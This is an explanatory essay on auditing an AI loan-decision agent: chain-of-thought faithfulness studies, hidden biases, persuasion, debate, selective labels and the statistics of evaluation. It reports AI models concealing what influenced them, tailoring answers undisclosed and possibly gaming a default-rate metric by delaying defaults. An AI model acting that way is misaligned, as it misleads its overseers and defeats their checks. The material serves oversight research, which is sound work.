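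The experiments on people therefore apply to the directors who buy the agent, the staff who supervise it and the auditors who test it. Hybrid accountability seems the most sensible default for them. A board judged only by its procedures might keep a poor agent because its paperwork is complete, while one judged only by repayment might drop a useful safeguard after one good year. The evidence for a hybrid is thin and comes mainly from one tournament with one set of weights. But individuals in that tournament's hybrid group lost little or no accuracy compared with those judged by outcome alone, and they explained themselves better.

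The weights should also depend on how much the lender can learn from its results. In the agent's first two years, a supervisor has few repayment results and would have to rely more on how carefully the lender tested the agent. As loans fall due, the supervisor can give results more weight. Chang and his colleagues suggested fitting the weights to the task but kept them at 50/50 throughout, so nobody has shown that shifting them works better.

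The research on training applies if the lender uses its results to train the agent. Suppose the supervisor judges the lender by how many loans default within two years, and the lender rewards the agent for keeping that number low. If the agent can grant extensions, it might learn to use them to delay defaults until the third year. This would improve the result on the supervisor's measure without making the loans safer. A human manager could do the same, but would at least know that the supervisor wanted sound loans and might hesitate to deceive it.

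Baker's experiment suggests that rewarding the agent for a good process also has a risk. A penalty for mentioning an applicant's postcode might stop the agent from mentioning it but not from using it. A better check would be for an auditor to change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

Some tests of this kind should stay out of training. If the lender trains the agent on every test the supervisor uses, passing them will become a less and less reliable sign of how the agent handles real firms. The supervisor could keep its own set of test applications secret and replace them once the lender has seen them.

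## Whether a written explanation shows how and how well an AI decided

Suppose the supervisor reads the lender's agent's explanation of a real refusal, which gives a fall in sales as the reason. The supervisor might hope to learn both how the agent decided and whether it decided well. How much the explanation shows about the first depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the output. Faithfulness doesn't determine whether the decision was good. An agent might misread a firm's sales of 200,000 euros as 20,000, refuse the firm, and faithfully report the lower figure as its reason. It might also refuse a firm because of its postcode and write that sales were the reason, yet be right that the firm would have defaulted.

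### Planting a hint

Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It looks like a record of the decision, but nothing guarantees that it lists everything that affected the answer. The standard test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
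3. If the model switches to C, assume that the hint made the difference.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, its rate is 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. They showed models a few worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models often chose A and gave other reasons for it. One of the 426 explanations that supported such an answer mentioned the pattern.

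Those models had no special training in reasoning, but in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models were not clearly more faithful.

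DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young thinks this is because his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. When he scored the same answers by searching for keywords and having other models judge the unclear ones, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless one knows which hints were used and how the answers were judged, so a lender shouldn't be able to advertise its agent as "90% faithful".

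How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of the hints that came from a stolen answer key, 54% of those from a professor, and only 36% of those that said the model had given the same answer before. The last figure matters to lenders because, if the owner complains and the lender asks the agent to look again, the agent may see its earlier refusal in the file, and that could influence it without appearing in its reasoning.

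The owner would also see less than the researchers did. Many models keep their reasoning separate from the final answer, and customers usually get only the answer. *Lie to Me* and a companion analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), both found a large gap between the two. The second covered 10,506 switched answers. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, while in 0.5% only the final answer mentioned it. These counts are based on keywords, so they include cases where the model mentioned the professor without stating that it had followed him. Still, the reasoning is more informative than the letter, and a lender that stores only the letter loses it.

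### Cues in the files an agent reads

An agent is seldom told the answer by a professor, but any of the emails, accounts and notes it fetches with software tools may influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 downloadable models in this situation, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and gave the model a clue to what the user would like to hear. The clue came either in the user's message or from a tool, and could be a plain summary ("this person is conservative") or raw material such as a browsing history.

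They then counted how often a model tailored its answer to the user without saying so in its reasoning. This depends on how often the model follows the user's preference and how often it discloses this when it does. If half of the answers follow the preference, and the reasoning mentions that decision in 60% of those, the undisclosed share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

All 15 models admitted tailoring less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. They also admitted it less often when they had to work out the preference from raw material. Hidden tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools, depending on the model. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the model admitted tailoring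 less often when the clue was in the user's message.

The researchers also tested whether another model could detect the tailoring. Their main checker, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer added one or two percentage points when the clue was in the message, and made no detectable difference when the clue came through a tool. A weaker checker gained slightly more from reading the reasoning.

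A model that adapts a political answer to its user may only be trying to be helpful, and the study did not include loans. But the lender's agent gets nearly all its information about a firm from documents and databases, and these models disclosed least when information came from those sources.

### A sentence about religion

A study of simulated loan applications, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the lender's problem. The researchers had a language model suggest details that might sway a decision, then produced two versions of each application that differed in only one of those details. A single pair proves little, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. If a detail has no influence, then across many pairs about as many decisions should change from refusal to approval as from approval to refusal. If the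 changes mostly go one way, the detail matters. The researchers called the influence unverbalised if the model's reasoning cited the detail in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved one and refused the other. In the refusal, it called the applicant's ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem, while in the approval it said good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals. It gave religion as a reason in 12.4% of the decisions that changed between versions.

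Other models had other unstated preferences. Five of the seven favoured women's loan applications by roughly two or three percentage points, and three favoured applicants with better English. These effects are small, and the stated financial reasons may have been decisive for most refused applicants, so the problem is hard to see from one file. Someone who read Claude's refusal would find a reasonable concern about debt, and would need to see the other version of the application to learn that this concern did not always lead to refusal.

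The method has its own limits. Rewriting an application to change one detail can accidentally change others, and a quality check removed 42% of the suggested details for reasons like this. Some of the remaining influences could be legitimate. When the researchers tested the method by secretly instructing a model to prefer certain applicants, the method detected 85% of these planted preferences. But it can find only influences that a person or a model has suggested testing.

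### Where written reasoning is more trustworthy

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Adding up three years of cash flows is harder without writing down the steps, but a model can follow a professor's hint without writing any, so the hint may not appear in its explanation. By that standard, the supervisor can put more trust in the agent's calculation of a firm's debts than in its remark that the business plan looked weak. The paper also mentions evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and this later text can't have produced the decision.

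As models improve, they need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. OpenAI's researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Training a model to pass checks on its reasoning can also make it less candid in what it writes.

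Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly, but this activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the numbers in words and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. Leaving out important information makes the rebuilt numbers less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this tool revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

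However, the training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate rebuild, and only indirectly for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. In December 2026 Lindsey said that tools that turn internal activity into text were useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools also require access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents its model from another company probably won't have.

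### Reasons that change with the settings

The reasons a model gives depend on how its operator has set it up. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models extra training on everyday rules about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned the rules as people had written them, while another learned reversed rules that put self-interest first. The models then faced dilemmas, such as whether an auditor should reveal that executives had interfered in a decision. Two researchers classified the models' reasons without knowing which version had written them.

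Without extra training, Meta's LLaMA model justified 40% of its choices by rules or professional limits and 40% by moral principles. After training on the reversed rules, it gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation, 85% of the time. An instruction in favour of honesty and fairness made this retrained version appeal to moral principles every time. The opposite instruction made the original model give self-interested reasons 85% of the time. Each figure comes from only about 20 responses, but the changes in LLaMA are too large to be chance. The other two models reacted somewhat differently.

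The retrained models mostly gave clear and consistent reasons for doing the wrong thing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a coherent justification is harder to contest than a muddled one, where people can see that something is wrong. They still want organisations to keep such reasons, even if a model wrote them after deciding, because a change in the reasons can reveal a change in the model's priorities. This is a good argument for an auditor who can compare thousands of explanations before and after an update, but a much weaker one for the owner of a single refused firm.

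In either case, the record should include the agent's instructions and version. If the lender tells the agent to "emphasise prudent use of public money", the agent's letters will probably include that phrase whether or not the instruction affected any decision.

### People misreport their reasons too

A human loan officer's explanation may be no more reliable than an AI's. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know why they did something. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible reason for their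 behaviour, much as an observer would, and mistake it for a memory.

In a later Swedish experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected. Most people did not notice, and explained why they had chosen it.

This weakens the argument that an agent whose explanations are sometimes unfaithful should not make decisions, since the same argument would disqualify the loan officer. It also helps explain why courts examine the record of a decision rather than the official's mind.

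The agent's mistakes spread further than an officer's, since the same unstated preference affects every application the agent handles. But they are also easier to find, because an auditor can run altered versions of an application through the agent, while an officer would remember the original file.

### What feature attribution computes

Many lenders estimate risk with statistical models that don't produce text. Lenders explain the models' results with feature attribution, which assigns each fact about an applicant a share of the result.

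One common method, called LIME, generates several thousand variations on the firm's application, with slightly higher or lower sales, debts and so on. It runs the model on all of them and fits the results with a simple formula in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For example, each extra 10,000 euros of sales might lower the estimated risk by 0.7 percentage points. The formula describes how the model behaves for firms much like this one, and may be badly wrong for a firm ten times the size.

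Another method uses Shapley values, which economists invented to divide the proceeds of joint work. It asks how the estimate changes when the model learns each fact, and averages over every order in which it could learn them. Suppose there are only two facts, the firm's fall in sales and its debts:

| What the model knows about the firm | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 4% |
| Only the fall in sales | 7% |
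| Only the debts | 5% |
| Both | 9% |

The fall in sales adds 3 percentage points if it is given to the model before the debts, and 4 if it is given after them, so its share is the average, 3.5 points. The debts add 1 or 2 points, depending on the order, so their share is 1.5. The two shares add up to the whole increase from 4% to 9%.

The model normally needs a value for every fact, so treating the sales as unknown means filling in figures from other firms. The answer can change with the choice of firms or the attribution method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared several attribution methods and found that none was best in every setting. It warns that a company that chooses a method by reputation may give people plausible but inaccurate explanations.

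Even a perfect attribution has a more basic limitation, because both calculations take the model's 9% as given and divide it up without using any information about whether firms repaid their loans.

### Why an odd explanation does not prove a wrong decision

An explanation might still reveal a mistake by conflicting with common sense. Suppose LIME shows that the firm would have had a better chance if it had asked for a larger loan. The owner could reasonably object that this makes no sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines how much such an objection proves.

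The three researchers distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be wrong. It is wrong in the stronger sense if the firm would have repaid, and in the weaker sense if the known facts about the firm don't justify a risk estimate above the lender's limit. A firm with a true default risk of 9% will probably repay, so refusing it will probably be wrong in the stronger sense. But if the limit is 6%, the refusal is right in the weaker sense, because the lender has decided not to take such risks.

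They then proved that, even if the owner's common sense is correct, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near this firm. For example, suppose the true risk is 9% for a loan of 20,000 euros and 10% for one of 25,000, but the model estimates 9% and 8%. LIME reveals that the model wrongly rates the larger loan as safer. But the model's estimate for the 20,000 euro loan the owner asked for is exactly right, so the refusal stands.

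The same goes for two other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation tells the owner what small change would have led to approval. If the change seems too trivial to matter, either the refusal or the hypothetical approval is wrong, but the owner can't tell which. An anchor is a set of facts that almost always leads the model to the same decision for similar firms. If those facts seem a poor reason for refusal, that again shows only that some decision in this group of similar cases is wrong. Since most models make some mistakes, the lender could admit the point and change nothing. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also doubts that counterfactual explanations give people enough grounds to demand that a decision be revoked, though it proposes improving them.

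Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The owner can show that the lender used a wrong figure and that the right one would have changed the decision. To check this, the owner would need to see the data and try corrected figures in the model. The owner can also produce evidence missing from the model's inputs, such as a signed contract with a new customer.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they build a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular firms. Suppose the lender builds 100 such models, and 70 would refuse the firm while 30 would approve it. Even without knowing the correct answer, the lender can tell that a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this firm, because 30 models are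 wrong if it should be refused and 70 are wrong if it should be approved.

This result reveals something about error before anyone has repaid or defaulted. But the 30% describes the lender's way of choosing a model. It does not mean that this particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the lender could reply that most of the models agree with its decision. The owner would have a strong case for a human review and a weaker one for getting the money. Agreement among all 100 models would not guarantee a correct decision either, since models that learned from the same misleading data may all make the same mistake.

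Ordinary explanations keep a more modest use. If the lender says truthfully that sales mattered most, the owner knows which figure to check first.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

These arguments concern what a careful reader could infer, but real readers often infer something else. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether explanations help users. Several studies have found that people rely more on an AI when they see an explanation, whether or not the AI is right.

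Doctors can also miss an AI model's bias when they are shown an explanation of its prediction. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the clinicians also saw a heat map. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80. Without heat maps, predictions from the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. With them, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily have been chance.

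People may miss a model's mistakes even when it is simple enough for them to see how it works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated a price were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them.

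Explanations did help in experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check, they followed fewer wrong answers. People can check a route through a maze in a few seconds by seeing whether it reaches the exit or hits a wall. A coloured patch on an X-ray is harder to check, because the clinician still has to make the diagnosis.

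### Persuasive answers and opposing arguments

Readers judge less reliably when the author is good at persuasion. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers about a text. The same was true of computer programs, where people became 18 percentage points more likely to accept one that didn't work.

A model doesn't need such training to be persuasive. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to talk them into an answer. Claude was more successful, even though the human persuaders could earn a bonus. Quiz takers' accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when Claude argued for right answers and fell by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. People were therefore responding more to the quality of the argument than to whether it was true.

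Some AI researchers have tried debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers so that a judge who knows less than they do hears both sides. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, presumably because the story gave more support to the debater arguing for the right answer.

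An earlier experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing both sides, and 74% after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for either answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate between models on a wider range of tasks, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge consistently did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and the results on mathematics and logic questions were mixed.

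The lender could use a second agent to argue for approving each firm that the first agent would refuse. This would be a good way to bring up an overlooked contract. In Khan's experiment, though, the story contained the answer, and software marked the debaters' genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. No document shows whether a firm will repay, so if two agents argued about the effect of a street closure, the more eloquent one might win.

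### Making a record that someone can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve people's decisions mainly when they help people verify the AI's answer. The maze and the marked quotations both fit this. A record of a loan decision would be useful to the extent that it consists of claims that someone can test:

| Claim in the record | Test |
|---|---|
| Sales were 200,000 euros last year | Open the accounts at the page cited |
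| The agent took the signed contract into account | Remove the contract and run the agent again |
| The fall in sales was decisive | Restore the earlier sales figure and run it again |
| The postcode played no part | Change only the postcode on several hundred applications |
| The risk of default is 9% | Compare similar estimates with what firms later repaid |

A clerk could do the first test by consulting only the document. This matters because a record can have every field filled in and still be false.

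The next three tests use altered cases, like those in Caputo's proposed audits, so the lender has to keep everything it needs to run the agent again. They don't depend on the agent's honesty, but their results need some interpretation. If restoring the sales figure turns the refusal into an approval, sales made a difference, though other factors may have too. If removing the contract changes nothing, the agent may have ignored it or found it too small to matter. A reviewer could then try a contract worth ten times as much. If the decision still doesn't change, the agent probably ignored the contract.

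Altered applications can also be unrealistic. A firm whose sales suddenly rise by half while its stock and wages stay the same may look like a fraud, and the agent might refuse it for that reason. And each test covers only the factor that someone thought to change.

With these tests, the supervisor could use a reasoned record to establish that the facts were right, that the agent responded to the reasons it gave, and that it did not respond to certain things it should have ignored. Only the last test in the table can show whether the 9% figure is accurate, and the supervisor cannot run that test until the loans fall due.

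## What results can show, and how long they take to show it

Two years after the lender's agent starts work, its first loans fall due. Of its first 1,000 applications, the agent granted 600 and refused 400. The supervisor can now see that 540 of the borrowers repaid and 60 defaulted.

### What the refusals hide

A decision is right if the agent lent to a firm that repaid or refused one that would have defaulted. The agent was right 940 times out of 1,000 (94%) if all 400 refused firms would have defaulted, but only 540 times (54%) if they all would have repaid. The repayment record is consistent with any figure in that range. Waiting for more loans wouldn't narrow it, because 100,000 applications with the same proportions would give the same range.

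Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a "label" is the recorded result of a case. They gave the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing him. Similarly, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that hospitals have a final diagnosis only for the patients they tested.

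*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes results that exist but are hidden from results that never come to exist. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could show which. A firm that was refused a loan never has one to repay, so the supervisor can only estimate whether it would have repaid from what happened to similar firms.

Ignoring the refusals can be badly misleading. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender, so they knew how every applicant would have behaved. About 1.4% of the loans a model approved appeared likely to go bad when they tested it on past borrowers, but the figure was about 21% when they tested it on the full range of applicants.

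### Comparing lenient and strict officers

One remedy is to compare people who approve applications at different rates. Suppose that before it bought the agent, the lender randomly assigned 500 applications to each of two officers. The strict officer granted 250 loans, of which 20 defaulted. The lenient one granted 350, of which 42 defaulted. Since the two groups of applications were alike, the 100 extra loans led to about 22 extra defaults, so roughly 78% of the firms that only the lenient officer would accept repaid their loans.

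The supervisor can test the agent on the same files by having it rank the lenient officer's 350 loans by risk, then striking out the 100 riskiest. If 15 of the remaining 250 defaulted, the agent chose better than the strict officer, who had 20 defaults among the same number of loans. With so few loans, though, the difference could be luck. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction.

In a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime.

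The method provides no information about firms that even the lenient officer refused. Officers may also act on things not in the file, such as how the owner came across in a meeting. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation and finds that the data can establish only a range for some measures of performance.

The ethical problem is that a firm's chance of a loan depends on who reviews its file. A lender that treated similar firms alike would have nothing to compare, and an agent that applies one risk limit to every firm leaves almost nothing to compare. The lender could make the comparison possible again by varying the limit at random, but it would then be deliberately treating similar firms differently.

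A gentler remedy is to check how refused applicants handled other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) followed credit reports after people applied for loans and found that rejected applicants defaulted more often on their other loans. But a firm that repays a small overdraft might still have struggled to repay a 20,000-euro loan, and the lender would have to keep watching people it had turned away.

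### Lending to refused firms at random

The most direct remedy is to grant some of the refused loans. Suppose the lender lends to 20 of the 400 refused firms, chosen at random, and 12 repay. The best estimate is that 60% of the refused firms would have repaid, but with only 20 loans the true share could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That would put the agent's accuracy across its 1,000 decisions between 62% and 80%. With 100 random loans and 60 repaid, the range for its accuracy would shrink to between 66% and 74%.

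This is a big improvement on a range of 54% to 94%, but the lender could lose up to 160,000 euros on eight defaults. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the normal way.

The random loans let the researchers check cheaper ways to estimate how often a model rates a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. Estimates based only on accepted borrowers were off by about 12 percentage points. Giving extra weight to accepted borrowers who resembled the refused ones didn't help. Filling in likely results for the refused applicants, using their existing scores, reduced the error to about one point. A lender might therefore need random loans only occasionally, to check that its estimates still work.

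A South African lender that charged about 200% interest a year tried something similar in 2004. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, describe how loan officers sorted the first-time applicants they had rejected into hopeless and borderline cases. A computer then randomly picked 325 of the 787 borderline applicants for the officers to approve, but they approved only 53% of them. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the 172 extra loans in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary first loans, but the extra loans still made a profit.

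Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had picked were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry than the others, but they did somewhat worse on measures of stress and depression. The lender told none of the applicants that chance had played a part. The borrowers who defaulted may have been worse off for being chosen, and the applicants left out missed a loan that might have helped them.

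*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries as fair in themselves. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who thought that someone with a claim to a scarce good is owed a chance at it, even if they end up without it. The argument is persuasive for borderline firms, but much less so for a firm that will almost certainly default, because the loan would probably harm it.

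Some research funders already fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots for the borderline ones, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026). Under this system, a tiny change in one reviewer's score can move a proposal from certain funding into the lottery, so the paper proposes making the chance of funding rise gradually with the score.

### Finding the better system without knowing how good it is

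The lender can also randomise who decides, without lending to anyone it has refused. Suppose its staff decide 1,000 applications and the agent decides another 1,000, dealt out at random. In each group, some unknown number of firms, X, would repay a loan. The wrong decisions are the loans that defaulted plus the sound firms that were refused, and the second number is X minus the loans that firms repaid:

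| Decided by | Repaid | Defaulted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 540 | 60 | 60 + (X − 540) = X − 480 |
| Agent | 570 | 50 | 50 + (X − 570) = X − 520 |

The agent made 40 fewer mistakes whatever X is, but the supervisor still doesn't know how many either of them made. X is the same in both groups only on average, so a real comparison needs enough cases to rule out luck.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomised whether the judge saw a risk score's recommendation, but the judge made every decision. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. This is a reason for caution about the New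 York estimates, although the two studies tested different algorithms.

Randomising the advice or the decider seems easier to justify than randomising loans, because every firm still gets a considered decision, as long as the lender doesn't know which advice or decider is better.

### How many decisions it takes

Even when every result is visible, small differences between systems are hard to detect. A system that is right 90% of the time will get about 900 of 1,000 decisions right, but could easily get 890 or 910. The standard error measures this variation. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of right decisions and n is the number of decisions. In this example, it is 0.95 percentage points.

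To tell this system from one that is right 92% of the time, the supervisor has to allow for luck in both scores. If each system decides n separate cases, the standard error of the gap is the square root of (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10)/n, or 0.1636/n. Two conventions then determine n:

- **5% significance.** The supervisor accepts that the systems differ only if the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ that much only 5% of the time.
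- **80% power.** If the systems really differ by two points, the supervisor wants to notice four times out of five. For that, the real gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.

Two percentage points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, so n = 2.8² × 0.1636 / 0.02², or about 3,200 decisions for each system. Distinguishing 91% from 90% would take about 13,500 each.

The supervisor needs fewer cases if both systems decide the same ones. Suppose both are right in 88% of cases and wrong in 6%, only the better one is right in 4%, and only the worse one is right in 2%. The first two groups don't show which system is better, so the standard test for such data counts only the cases where the systems disagree, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. About 1,200 shared cases would be enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the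 gain from shared questions "free", because even unrelated language models tend to do badly on the same questions.

Related cases, by contrast, make an estimate less precise. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what it would be if the questions were unrelated. Firms that borrow in the same town or the same recession are also related, so 3,200 loans from one good year may be much weaker evidence than they appear.

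The lender decides 10,000 applications a year and grants about 6,000. To detect a difference between default rates of 8% and 10% for staff and agent, it would need the same 3,200 loans from each. It could make those loans in 13 months, but the last ones would not fall due for another two years. A lender that makes 600 loans a year would need more than twelve years, including the two-year wait.

### Ruling out a disaster

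Some mistakes, such as wiping the lender's records, are so serious that even a few would be too many. Suppose the supervisor wants to be 95% confident that an agent does this less than once in 10,000 decisions. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no disasters in n decisions would be 0.9999ⁿ. That is 37% after 10,000 decisions, 14% after 20,000 and 5% after 30,000. A clean record would therefore be surprising enough to rule out that rate only after about 30,000 decisions.

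Dividing three by an error rate gives roughly the number of error-free decisions needed to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. An audit of 300 files without errors therefore still leaves room for an error rate of about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many clean tests to rule out. If one disaster does happen, the supervisor needs about 47,000 decisions without a second to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence.

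A short record without harm is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose a system causes harm either once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000, and the supervisor thinks both equally likely. By Kaur's figures, 520 clean tests would lower the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. A test aimed at a suspected fault can be far more informative. If 90% of unsafe systems would fail it but only 10% of safe ones would, a single pass shifts the odds that a system is safe about as much as 4,400 clean ordinary tests would shift the odds between the two harm rates.

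The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same and that disasters occur independently. An agent could handle 30,000 ordinary files safely and then fail on every file that contains a certain hidden instruction. If the lender updates the system every month, each version decides only about 830 applications, so a month without a disaster rules out only disaster rates above roughly 1 in 280.

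### Results that arrive after the system has gone

Monthly updates also limit what ordinary results can show. By the time the first loans fall due, the lender has updated the agent about 24 times since granting them. The repayment record on those loans is good evidence of how well the lender chose and tested its software two years ago, but weaker evidence about the agent it uses now.

Organisations change as well. The South African lender agreed to the experiment because its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The results suggested the managers were right, but the lender became part of a bank holding company before it could act on them.

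### Proxy measures and what they leave out

A supervisor who can't wait two years might count missed payments in the first three months. This is a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for the result the supervisor cares about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use predictions about a person's future to make decisions about that person. It identifies 47 examples and studies eight closely.

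One algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that this underestimated Black patients' needs, because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the problem would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A supervisor who checked only whether the predicted costs were accurate would have missed the problem.

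A proxy can also stop tracking the goal once people are rewarded for scoring well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass surgeons' patients. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons then operated on healthier patients, while sicker heart patients did worse.

Selective labels make the same trick easy for a lender. Suppose the agent had granted only the 300 safest of its 600 loans, and 12 of those had defaulted. The default rate would have fallen from 10% to 4%, but the lender would also have turned away 252 firms that did repay, and nobody would have known that they would. A supervisor who rewards a low default rate therefore also has to monitor the volume of lending, and check now and then that early missed payments still predict defaults.

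### When people disagree about the result

Even with a complete record, the auditor and the minister would count successes differently. Suppose firms repaid 540 of the 600 loans. The auditor might subtract 40 that firms could have got from an ordinary bank, leaving 500 successes, or 83%. The minister might instead add to the 540 another 25 loans that defaulted after keeping people in work, making 565, or 94%.

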